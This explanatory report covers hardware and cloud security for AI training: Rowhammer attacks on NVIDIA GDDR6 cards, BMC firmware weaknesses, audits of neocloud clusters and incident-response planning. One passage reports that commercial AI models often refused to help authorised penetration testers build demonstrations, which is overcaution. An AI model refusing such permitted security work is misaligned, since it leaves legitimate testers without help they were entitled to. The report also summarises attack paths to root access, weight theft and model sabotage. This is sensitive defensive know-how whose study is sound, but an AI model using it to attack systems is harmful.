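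- The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), it is off in default BIOS settings.

### From wrong answers to control of the server

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Their attack, *GPUHammer*, flipped only eight bits across four banks (sections of the memory), but one flip in another user's image-recognition model cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker and the victim had to take turns using the same card. Turning on error-correcting code (ECC) stopped the attack.

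In April 2026 three teams went further by attacking page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. NVIDIA cards keep these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can reach them. If a bit flip changes the right entry, the attacker's program can rewrite its own permissions and read or change anything on the card.

Hu and colleagues extended this to the host. Once they knew where the usable bit flips were, their program took 63 seconds on average to gain access to all of the host's memory. In the demonstration, the victim program printed the location of its secret, which a real attacker would have to find. They also tested 25 cards and found bit flips on 16 of 17 A6000s but on none of the eight cards from the next generation. Among the vulnerable A6000s, the number of flips per gigabyte ranged from 233 to 4,051, so results from one card don't reliably predict those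 from another.

*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, describes an attack that also reached the host's memory and gained root access, or full administrator control of the server. The paper reports more than 1,100 bit flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060. Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained root access with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the card write to some of the host's memory, and NVIDIA's driver trusted the data there. The researchers corrupted that data, which made the driver write where it shouldn't. On the card itself, they stole cryptographic keys and language model weights. They also changed a single instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library, which cut the accuracy of some models to zero without altering their weights, so a check of the weights would not have caught the change.

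ECC was off in all these experiments and would have stopped the attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more intense form of Rowhammer that ECC does not reliably stop. With ECC off, it caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the original attack. With so many flips, two or three are likely to land in the same group of 16 bytes.

| Attack | Card | Memory | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
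|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined another user's model |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | Off | Read and changed all host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | Off | Root access to the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | On | Root access to the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | On | Control of page tables in about a minute |
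| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | On | Off | Root access, using errors that ECC detected |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | On | On | Root access, using one error that ECC missed |

### How error correction failed

With ECC on, the Toronto team attacked four banks of the A6000 and caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct. Each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. That alone is a way to put a machine out of service. A crash came after every 1.02 hours of attack on average, and a reset of a cloud node takes about 0.3 hours, so the share of time lost is

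0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

The driver took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program after an uncorrectable error. During that time, the program could still use the corrupted page table to gain root access if the IOMMU was off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places suitable for the attack.

Three flips in one group are worse because the error-correcting code can misidentify them as a single flip somewhere else. The card then changes a fourth bit that was correct and records a successful correction, while the program keeps running on wrong data. The team found one such error, which was enough to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

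The claim that Rowhammer defeats both protections together therefore depends on one error on one card. But the four banks were only about 1% of that card's memory, so the rest probably contains more such errors. Finding a usable error without setting off the card's defences took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

The researchers tested ECC only on the A6000. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on, so those customers couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice to use it against Rowhammer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly reported root access on all four cards with ECC on.

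### Whether this threatens large training accelerators

None of these attacks has worked on the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large training accelerators, which is made of chips stacked beside the processor. All the successful attacks were on GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. GPUThor caused no bit flips on an NVIDIA A30, a data centre card with HBM2, and the original GPUHammer attack caused none on an A100, which companies have used widely for training.

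These results are reassuring but don't show that HBM is immune. The A30 test covered only one gigabyte of memory and used attack patterns developed for GDDR6. Hu and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work that found Rowhammer errors in HBM2 chips, though not by attacking an accelerator. NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be at risk, including Hopper and Blackwell, which companies use to train large models. Newer HBM has extra error correction inside the memory chips, but the GPUThor researchers expect several bit flips at once to remain a problem.

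A company that trains its models on HBM accelerators may still use GDDR6 cards for smaller jobs. If those cards are in the same cluster, an attacker who takes over their host may find passwords or network connections that give access to the rest of the cluster.

### How NVIDIA responded

When the first attack became public in July 2025, NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC and said that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The GPUBreach team told NVIDIA about its attack that November, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. (Google paid the team a $600 reward.)

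In August 2026, after a warning from the GPUThor team, NVIDIA published new advice, which is summarised by OSG (2026), an organisation that supports shared research computing in the United States. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but advises using it with the IOMMU and doesn't present it as a complete remedy. It also recommends data centre products where security matters most, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and a review of how customers share cards. A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the hardware.

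The new advice is sound because ECC blocks the four earlier attacks, and the IOMMU then blocks the root access that relied on errors ECC had detected, leaving only the much rarer silent errors. The benefit of monitoring is less clear, because the researchers did not test whether an operator would have noticed them during those four days.

### Weaknesses in the baseboard management controller

An attacker who takes over a BMC has much the same powers as an administrator standing at the server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own security researchers examined widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). They found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. NVIDIA's DGX H100 training servers also rely on BMCs, which is one reason the company tests them. These were some of the main weaknesses:

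| Weakness | What the attacker needs | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time the BMC took to answer a login revealed valid usernames | Network access to the BMC | Easier password guessing | Network isolation and long random passwords |
| The BMC stored encrypted passwords beside their keys | A BMC login | Every account's password | Keys in separate secure hardware |
| Login code didn't check the length of its input | Network access but no password | The attacker's own code runs on the BMC | A firmware update and standard memory protections |
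| The BMC could rewrite the server's boot settings | Control of the BMC | Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up, is off | A firmware update and checks of the boot firmware |

The third weakness was easy to exploit because the firmware lacked protections that have been standard on ordinary computers for years. AMI produced patches, but each server maker then had to pass them on and each operator had to install them.

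Attackers have also exploited such weaknesses outside the laboratory. A later flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085, let a remote attacker bypass the BMC's login. On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to NIST's record. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, and federal agencies had three weeks to address it. The listing does not show how many servers attackers reached or whether any were in AI clusters.

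Criminals had been using BMCs for years by then. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security researcher HD Moore traced attacks back to at least 2018, when a ransomware group got into servers through their BMCs. He also reported a scan of the public internet that found about 84,000 BMCs, although NVIDIA and others advise operators never to expose them. The scan covered servers of every kind, so it doesn't show how well AI companies protect theirs.

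Many of the weaknesses were old. About 40,600 of the machines in the scan answered IPMI, a standard protocol for managing servers remotely. Of those, 59% would send a scrambled form of a password to anyone who requested it, and an attacker could then try to guess the password offline. Researchers published this problem in 2013, but no patch can remove it because the protocol requires the exchange. Logins without a username, another problem from 2013, can be turned off in the settings, but 19% of the machines still allowed them.

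Moore also examined 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers, using language models for much of the work, and counted 123 confirmed findings. He had nine physical servers from two manufacturers and had to study the other firmware through analysis or emulation, so the total is less certain than a count of successful attacks on real machines. But if one researcher can now search this much firmware, attackers can too, and operators may have less time to install patches.

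### Why reinstalling the server may not help

After a break-in, administrators often erase a server's disks and reinstall its operating system. This doesn't clean the BMC, which has its own processor, memory and storage chip. Even replacing the disks leaves the BMC's storage untouched, and the BMC keeps running when the server is shut down.

An intruder who remains in the BMC can then attack the clean system. NVIDIA's researchers used their BMC access to open a command line on the server without a password for its operating system. Moore describes Dell servers that run software supplied by the BMC before the operating system starts. This is a normal feature, but an intruder could also use it.

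Updating the firmware may not remove malicious software from a BMC, because the BMC may control its own update. In 2021, researchers described iLOBleed, malicious software on Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers that faked firmware updates and stayed in place. Administrators who checked the controller's version number could be shown a false one.

Attacks can also go from the server to the BMC. Moore found that on some systems, anyone with root access to the server can create a BMC account without a BMC password. This is a particular problem for neoclouds that give customers full control of a machine, since one customer could leave a backdoor in the BMC before the next customer gets the machine. It also makes Rowhammer more serious. The published Rowhammer attacks stop at root access to the host, but on such a server an attacker could go on to the BMC and keep access after the operating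 system is reinstalled.

### Tests that operators can run

To tell which of these attacks apply, an operator needs a firmware inventory that records each node's accelerator model, memory type, BMC maker and firmware versions. The server's brand may not show whose firmware it runs, because manufacturers sell AMI's firmware inside their own products. NIST's record of CVE-2024-54085 lists several NetApp systems as well as AMI versions before 12.7 and 13.5. OSG recommends a similar inventory of accelerators, starting with shared machines that have GDDR6 cards. The operator can check the inventory against randomly chosen nodes.

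An integrity check examines the firmware itself instead of relying on its reported version number. The check usually computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and compares it with the manufacturer's. Because a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) can report false results, something else has to read the firmware, such as a separate security chip or a device that a technician connects to the storage chip. To test the check, engineers can put a harmlessly altered image on a spare server and see whether anyone notices the change. Neoclouds have reason to run integrity checks each time a customer returns a node.

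Operators should also check ECC and IOMMU settings on the running machine, because the configuration file may be out of date. They should repeat the check after resets, repairs and reinstallations, and make sure customers can't turn the protections off. Customers who rent GDDR6 cards should ask whether ECC is on, since some providers leave it off.

Memory-error alerts have to fire early, because an attacker may need days to prepare but only minutes to finish. The Toronto team found about 1,500 new bit flips an hour on the A6000 with ECC off. If ECC were on, most of them would appear as corrected errors, far more than a healthy card should produce. The card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator who checks it once a day could miss most of the attack. Corrected errors also matter because the card records the dangerous three-bit error as one of them.

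A failing chip can produce the same alert. One way to tell the difference is to run the suspect program on another card of the same model, away from other customers. If the errors recur there, the program is probably causing them; otherwise, the original chip is probably faulty. Engineers can test the alert by feeding false error counts into the monitoring system and timing how long someone takes to respond.

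To test the isolation of the management network, an engineer can log in to a node as a customer would and try to reach its BMC and those of neighbouring nodes. Every attempt should fail. The engineer should also check which network port each BMC uses, because many can share the server's ordinary port instead of using their own. If a BMC shares that port, it may be on the customers' network even though the network diagram shows it on a separate one. Some servers also have an internal connection to the BMC that bypasses every switch and firewall, so the operator has to restrict and test it on the server itself.

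## What security audits of working clusters found

Checking whether operators have their protections switched on requires examining working clusters. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe doing this for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates neoclouds. From April to July 2026, the firm extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. The flaws it describes were mostly simple and already public, but on some clusters they let one customer see another's machines or activity, and on one they let a customer run code in another's environment.

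### Kinds of test and the permission they need

| Test | What the testers do | Access they need | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration check | Compare software versions and settings with recommended ones | A customer's login, or an administrator's for the provider's own settings | The customer for its own machines, the provider for the rest |
| Penetration test | Try to break in through the weaknesses they find | Often a customer account, sometimes with diagrams and help from staff | The owner of every system involved, in writing |
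| Red team exercise | Pursue a goal, such as copying a model, without warning the defenders | Whatever the imagined attacker would have | Senior managers, including someone who can stop the exercise |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders look for flaws and earn money for valid reports | Whatever the public or any customer can reach | The company, through published rules |

A version check takes minutes and carries little risk, but it can mislead. Suppliers sometimes repair an old version without changing its main version number, and current software can have unsafe settings. A penetration test is more reliable because it shows whether an attacker can use a weakness to get in. A red team exercise also tests the defenders, for example by showing how long they take to notice that the team has copied a model.

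Permission to test is harder to get on shared machines. A customer can approve tests of its own account, but not tests that might expose other customers' data or crash their jobs. At a site like Abilene, a full test would need the agreement of Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI. Testers can reduce the risk by opening two accounts and trying to break into one from the other, so that any data they reach is their own.

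### How SemiAnalysis tested the clusters

The tests were part of ClusterMAX 3.0, the latest round of the firm's ratings. Providers supplied the clusters, and the testers worked mainly with a customer's access. The audit came first and took a few minutes. Performance tests took a few hours, and reliability tests, which included simulated hardware failures, took a few days. The testers also interviewed providers and customers about things a customer can't check by logging in, such as how the provider manages firmware.

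In earlier rounds, SemiAnalysis had checked little more than whether software was up to date. This time the testers kept finding simple weaknesses, so they moved on to fuller security audits. They relied on public descriptions of known flaws, some more than three years old, and developed no new attacks. They used AI models to help build demonstrations, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models often refused, even though the testing was authorised. The testers therefore wrote much of the code themselves or with open-weight models, which were less capable and sometimes produced demonstrations that didn't work.

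The auditors usually stopped once they had shown that a protection was missing. When a network revealed the names of other customers' machines, they didn't try to enter those machines. They ran code across the boundary between customers only when both accounts were their own. They went further with one provider's monitoring database, confirming that they could retrieve real customers' logs and measurements. Before a formal penetration test, the testers and the provider would normally agree on whether the testers may do this.

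### Old software with known flaws

Many providers run customers' programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Containers on the same machine share an operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are, which each have their own.

One flaw that breaks this barrier is CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to accelerators. (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.) The toolkit runs a helper program with full privileges on the host, and that program accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use those settings to take control of the host and everything else running there. *NVIDIAScape*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, gives its severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025,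 and NVIDIA published a security notice and a repaired version of the toolkit that July.

At least nine months later, Nanos and colleagues could still use this flaw to escape from containers at several providers. Those containers ran inside virtual machines, so the testers gained control of the virtual machine but not the physical server, and they stopped there. The virtual machine adds a useful barrier, but not an infallible one, since their findings also include breakouts from virtual machines on shared servers.

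Even a provider with a good rating could run outdated software. Microsoft's Azure, which then had a Gold rating, passed all four version checks in one comparison, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in another environment. An unnamed provider with a Bronze rating failed all four checks because its NVIDIA software, container programs and network card firmware were outdated. Only a handful of the neoclouds had an automatic system for following security notices. Most of the others patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often.

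### Networks that revealed other customers

Many training clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network fabric. Partition keys separate customers by determining which machines can communicate with one another, and other keys protect the network's management functions. NVIDIA describes the keys as values that prove who is making a request.

On one cluster, the provider had created a separate partition but left the default one active. It also had not protected the network's directory with the right key. Using an ordinary diagnostic program, the testers saw 532 machine names and connection points, including some that identified other customers. They stopped and told the provider which keys to change. This case appears to date from November 2025, before the 2026 round.

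Another provider had assigned the testers' four nodes to both a private partition and the default partition. The nodes couldn't complete a basic connection test with each other, yet the testers could see 80 nodes on the fabric. The key that stops an unauthorised machine from changing network settings was missing. The provider explained that it had rushed to make the machines available and hadn't finished the cluster's final checks. On the same cluster, anyone who stole a single key belonging to the provider would have had full control of every node.

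An intruder who can see a machine's name can't necessarily read its data, and neither case demonstrated access to another customer's files. But an intruder can use a list of machines to identify customers and decide where to look next.

NVIDIA already offers remedies. Its security profile for shared InfiniBand clusters turns on a full set of protective keys. The network hardware enforces the separation between customers, so even a customer with full control of a server can't switch it off. NVIDIA's network management software can also report errors in the partition and key settings. An operator could run that report before handing over a cluster and after every change.

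### One credential for all the monitoring data

Cloud companies often give customers a dashboard of their cluster's telemetry. On one provider's dashboard, the testers saw their own four nodes and a machine belonging to someone else. The provider corrected the display, but the testers then found that the dashboards separated customers' data only on the screen. Each customer's dashboard fetched its data with a credential that could read every customer's logs and measurements.

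The other customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The exposed data covered accelerator use, project names, storage use, firewall measurements and the number of requests customers' AI models were receiving. This data can reveal a good deal about a company's work, even though it doesn't include model weights. Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training from other work by power draw alone, and these records also included names.

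The database itself should refuse requests for another customer's data, and each dashboard should have a credential that works only for its own customer. Then a mistake in the display would produce an error message or an empty chart. The provider fixed the problem within a week, and the testers checked the repair.

### DPUs within customers' reach

Cloud companies use DPUs to keep their network rules out of customers' control. However, NVIDIA's default setting treats the server's administrator as trusted, and that administrator is the customer when a neocloud rents out whole servers.

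With the default setting, the customer's server has a direct link to the DPU's processors. Nanos and colleagues looked for that link at a handful of providers and found it on at least one server. They don't describe using it to take over the DPU. A customer who did so could interfere with the rules that separate customers, and the changes would remain after the provider reinstalled the server's operating system, as changes to a BMC can.

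NVIDIA provides a stricter mode that blocks access from the server. The testers recommend that operators check which mode each DPU is in, restrict the link, and reinstall the DPU's software and firmware whenever a server changes hands. The testers checked few providers, so their finding shows that the mistake happens but provides little evidence of how common it is.

### How small errors added up

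The most serious case involved a provider that ran several customers on one Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that assigns containers to nodes. The provider used another program, vCluster, to give each customer its own controls, but left them sharing the nodes underneath. The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other customers' workspaces, then found further weaknesses:

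| Protection | What the testers found | What it should have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Separate nodes for each customer | Customers shared nodes | An escape from one container exposing another customer |
| Up-to-date software | Software was more than two years old | The use of flaws that suppliers had already fixed |
| Network rules that block traffic unless someone allows it | The rules weren't properly enforced | One customer's programs contacting another's |
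| Private addresses for each node's control software | Public internet addresses | Outsiders reaching that software at all |

Together these weaknesses gave the testers three possible ways to steal credentials and run code in another customer's environment. They built a demonstration of one in an afternoon, with a second account from the provider as the victim.

One of the real customers on the cluster was a company that served AI models to the public. An attacker who reached its systems might have read users' prompts or altered the models' answers. Altered answers are especially dangerous to people who use coding agents, because some agents run the commands they receive without asking for approval. An attacker could therefore use a weakness at a neocloud to run commands on the computers of people who aren't its customers.

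Layered defence is meant to prevent one mistake from going this far. Suppose a cluster has three barriers between customers, and each has a one in ten chance of being broken. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are broken at once is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

If one cause breaks all three layers, the chance that they all fail could be as high as one in ten. The failures on this cluster probably weren't independent, because poor maintenance can leave old software, settings and designs in place together. The containers inside virtual machines were better protected because the virtual machine didn't depend on the toolkit that had failed. An operator adding a layer therefore has to check whether the same mistake, password or missed update could defeat both the new layer and the others.

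vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms the main points and blames the provider's configuration. The company says that its documentation tells operators to use private nodes, which aren't shared between customers, wherever they need strong isolation. It also acknowledges that it originally designed the software for use inside large companies. Private nodes became generally available only in August 2025, so if the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, it would have had to upgrade before it could follow that advice. It eventually did upgrade, after several months of reminders from the testers and help from vCluster.

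### What the providers did

Nanos and colleagues gave providers 90 days to fix reported flaws, and every provider met the deadline. The testers either checked each repair themselves or received written confirmation of it. Written confirmation is weaker evidence, because a provider might repair the cluster it lent for testing and overlook the same setting elsewhere.

When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis told that provider's current and prospective customers and its investors about the problem. The marketing team of the provider with the visible endpoints twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about them, saying that the sentence could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

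### How far the findings apply

The sample is not random. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) counts 323 providers in the market, and the 25 that received extensive testing are about 8% of them. A provider that lends a cluster to a ratings firm has reason to prepare it carefully, which would make the results look better than normal service. But the results would look worse if the provider lent a cluster that wasn't quite ready, as happened with the missing network key. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

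Counts by type of flaw are also incomplete. The testers report container escapes at "multiple providers" and at least one reachable DPU, but these reports can't be turned into rates for the 32 clusters. The published cases therefore don't establish the title's claim about "most" neoclouds, but they do show that all these mistakes occur on working commercial clusters, some with sensitive customers.

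SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the results because it also sells subscriptions and consulting. Its ratings compare providers with each other, not with a fixed security standard. vCluster agrees with the audit but notes that one of the 142 rating criteria mentions its product by name, which makes its agreement less independent. Providers with good ratings also have reason to endorse the system. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next*, a response to its top rating in 2025, calls such reports "live audits" of its engineering judgment. The individual findings are more persuasive than the ratings because they're specific enough for a provider to check and fix.

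The testers weren't a red team either. Their work shows where an attacker could get in, but not how quickly a provider would notice.

Other evidence supports these findings. Before reporting its NVIDIA flaw, Wiz had found similar container escapes that exposed customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that host AI models. Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and trusted only one with customers' work. Wendell wrote on X that some of them lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. This is the opinion of a large customer, not an audit, and he gave no technical details. Companies usually keep the penetration tests they pay for confidential, so public reports are a poor guide to how much testing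 they do.

### Whether AI is uncovering more flaws

AI models can now search code for weaknesses, which could leave operators with many more patches to install. Contrary to their expectations, Nanos and colleagues found no clear rise in the number of disclosed flaws in five widely used pieces of software: NVIDIA's driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. The figures for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of these servers, were mixed and not statistically significant.

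But the testers also found that disclosures of flaws rose significantly more at companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to find them, than at companies outside it. Disclosures also rose across NVIDIA's and AMD's wider AI software, though the testers thought heavier use and frequent code changes explained this better than AI bug-hunting did.

Broader counts of security flaws have risen sharply. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations, including NVIDIA and Linux, in June 2026, and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find flaws by itself, was about 490. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number of flaws fixed per Linux release rose from roughly 500 to more than 1,500, mainly because of AI tools, although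 many of the flaws were minor. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that disclosures of all kinds had passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November.

These counts can differ without contradicting each other. Five programs are a small sample, and a flaw may reach the public record weeks or months after someone finds it. A count also rises when more people look for bugs, even if the software is no worse. Still, the wider figures suggest that the lack of a clear rise in those five programs is not typical. SemiAnalysis itself was much more alarmed by November. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity and warns that neoclouds are becoming targets.

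Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers disclose. The security research group Cisco Talos found that the number of flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 rose 49% from a year earlier, while the number known to have been exploited rose 13%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar gap for flaws found by AI. The gap may not last, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

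Operators therefore have to choose which patches to install first. The common rule of starting with machines that face the internet works badly for shared clusters. Wiz warns that internet exposure is irrelevant to the container flaw, because the attack arrives inside the container. On a neocloud, a paying customer can supply that container.

### Advance notice and bug bounties

NVIDIA runs a programme that tells participating companies about some flaws before the public hears of them, which gives a neocloud time to prepare a patch and schedule interruptions to customers' jobs. Nanos and colleagues recommend joining it, but also report an argument against such secrecy from Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development. He says flaws found by AI are hardly secret, because other people with the same tools will probably find them too.

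Advance notice can help with patching even if an attacker already knows about the flaw. But it wouldn't have done much for the providers that were still vulnerable to the container escape, because they hadn't installed a fix that had been public for at least nine months.

Bug bounties can bring in reports from people a company would never have hired. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle publish rules for testing their clouds, including "safe harbour" terms that protect researchers from legal action if they follow the rules. Microsoft and Google offer top rewards of more than $100,000. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid bounties. The others offered at most a contact address for reports, which gives researchers less reason to spend weeks on a difficult flaw and may leave it unclear what testing the company permits.

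A bounty also takes staff time. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that some programmes have shut down and others have banned AI-written submissions because these took so long to sort through, and it warns that the backlog could delay patches. A neocloud that already takes a month or more to install published fixes would probably gain more from installing them faster than from paying outsiders to find new flaws.

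## How emergency plans work and what exercises test

A neocloud that takes a month to install a security fix needs to know what it will do if an intruder gets in first. An emergency plan settles who makes the decisions and what they do. A plan for a computing cluster might have eight steps:

1. A trigger starts the response. It might be an alarm, a customer's complaint or a warning from a government agency.
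2. The person on duty assigns a severity level, which determines whom to call and what they may do without asking permission.
3. One person takes command. Others repair machines, talk to customers and keep a timed record of decisions, but they all take instructions from that person.
4. The team contains the problem.
5. It preserves evidence before anyone wipes, restarts or replaces the equipment.
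6. It notifies everyone who needs to know, including the authorities where the law sets a deadline.
7. It returns trusted machines to service and restarts the work.
8. It reviews what happened and changes the plan.

In practice the steps overlap. A reporting deadline may arrive before the team has contained the problem, and switching off a server to contain an intruder destroys the evidence in its memory.

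### How the steps differ between emergencies

| Step | Suspected theft of model weights | Corrupted training run | Cooling failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An account copies checkpoints it has never used before | Two machines get different results from the same calculation | Coolant flow drops and several racks warm up |
| Severity | Highest level until the team can rule out theft | Depends on how many checkpoints may be bad | Depends on how many racks are heating up, and how fast |
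| In command | Head of security | Head of the training team | The building's duty manager |
| Containment | Block outgoing transfers and revoke credentials | Remove the suspect node and stop deleting old checkpoints | Reduce the load, save a checkpoint and shut down racks |
| Evidence | Login, storage and network records, and copies of memory | The bad checkpoint, the order of the training data and the suspect chip | Sensor records and the broken part |
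| Notification | Authorities and the other companies at the site | Cloud company and chip maker | Customers and sometimes authorities |
| Recovery | New credentials and clean firmware, then a restart | Restart from a checkpoint confirmed on other machines | Repair, then a return to service in stages |
| Review | How the intruder got access | Why nobody noticed sooner | Why backup cooling didn't take over |

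Checkpoints don't help with a theft, because restoring the model doesn't retrieve the stolen copy. The team has to act before the copying finishes. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the intruder's connection carries one billion bits per second. Copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the team needs three hours to find an executive who can approve the response, the intruder will already have a full copy.

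If no data is leaving the cluster yet, the team may prefer to watch the intruder for a while. An intruder who loses one stolen password may switch to another, so it can be better to find all of the intruder's access and cut it off at the same time. The risk is that the intruder could start copying data out while the team is watching.

The main danger in a corrupted training run is losing the last good checkpoint. Training software often deletes old checkpoints to save space, so eventually every remaining copy may contain the error. Stopping the deletion has almost no downside, and the team can do it before it knows whether the alarm is real. The team should also set the suspect node aside for examination, although a cluster with three spares, like Lablup's, can do this for only three nodes before the job has too few to run on.

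A cooling failure leaves much less time. Suppose the cooling loop of a 120-kilowatt GB200 rack holds 100 litres of water, which keeps circulating after the building stops removing the heat. It takes 4.2 kilojoules to warm a litre of water by 1°C, so the water warms by

120 ÷ (100 × 4.2) ≈ 0.29°C per second, or about 17°C per minute

That is too little time for people to meet and decide what to do, so the first actions have to be automatic. Saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds on Lablup's cluster, so the software might complete one save before the racks shut down.

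The first guess about the cause of a failure may be wrong. If an intruder has changed the cooling controls, an ordinary repair could destroy the evidence. The building's manager should therefore save the control system's records even when the problem looks like a broken pump. The plan also needs a rule for handing command to the security team.

### What it costs to stop a training run

Stopping a run without warning loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. For *N* accelerators, a checkpoint of age *A* and a restart time *R*, the loss is *N* × (*A* + *R*). With 16,384 accelerators, a checkpoint 20 minutes old and an hour to restart, that is

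16,384 × (20 + 60) ÷ 60 ≈ 21,800 accelerator-hours

At an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the stop costs about $44,000. Each hour the cluster then sits idle during an investigation adds about $33,000, so a 12-hour investigation would bring the total to roughly $437,000. These figures exclude staff time and the cost of finishing the model late.

An orderly stop is cheaper because saving a fresh checkpoint first keeps the latest 20 minutes of work, worth about $11,000. If the run may be corrupt, the fresh checkpoint is useful mainly as evidence, and it must not overwrite an older one.

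Hesitation can be rational. Suppose an alarm suggests that a run is corrupt, and engineers can find out for certain in an hour while training continues. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. If they stop at once and the alarm is false, they waste 80 minutes. If they wait and it is real, they waste 60 minutes more than they would have by stopping. Waiting loses less time on average when

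60*p* < 80(1 − *p*), which means *p* < 4/7, or about 57%

Cluster size and the price of computing don't affect the answer, because they multiply both sides equally. But the calculation assumes that wasted time is the only harm.

A theft could do far more harm. If a company would lose $50 million from the theft of its weights, and stopping the run would prevent it, a stop that costs $44,000 is worthwhile whenever the probability of theft is above about 0.09%. But if the company had five alarms that weak a day and stopped for each one, it would lose 6 hours and 40 minutes of training daily, or 28% of its time. An intruder could also halt training by setting off alarms.

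The company can avoid much of this dilemma by first blocking outgoing transfers from checkpoint storage. Training traffic normally stays inside the cluster, so the run can often continue during the block, which gives the team more time to decide whether to stop it. This doesn't work if the intruder controls the equipment that does the blocking, which is one reason to keep that equipment separate from the nodes.

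### Who may stop it

Even when stopping is the better choice by the numbers, the person on duty may hesitate for personal reasons. A false alarm costs the company $44,000 straight away, and everyone knows who made the decision. The harm from waiting may never happen, or may come to light months later when nobody remembers who was on shift.

Companies can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance who can stop a run. On every shift, someone at the site or on call should be able to stop one without permission, up to an agreed cost, with a deputy in case that person doesn't answer. Managers should promise not to punish honest mistakes. Above the agreed cost, the plan can require someone senior to decide within a fixed time and state what happens if they don't. For suspected theft, the default might be to keep transfers blocked.

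On rented clusters, the companies involved have to settle the same question in their contract. A cloud company may need to isolate a node to protect its other customers before the developer using that node agrees. At a site with Abilene's division of roles, the building's operator may have to cut power to racks that belong to one company and are running another's job. The developer can ask for enough warning to save a checkpoint, but it can't expect the operator to wait for its approval while the coolant heats up.

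### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law applies this kind of preparation to national emergencies. It divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, monitoring for early signs of trouble, responding and rescuing people, and recovering and rebuilding. The first two phases come before any damage, and all the steps from containment onwards belong to the last two. The authorities have used the system for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health emergencies.

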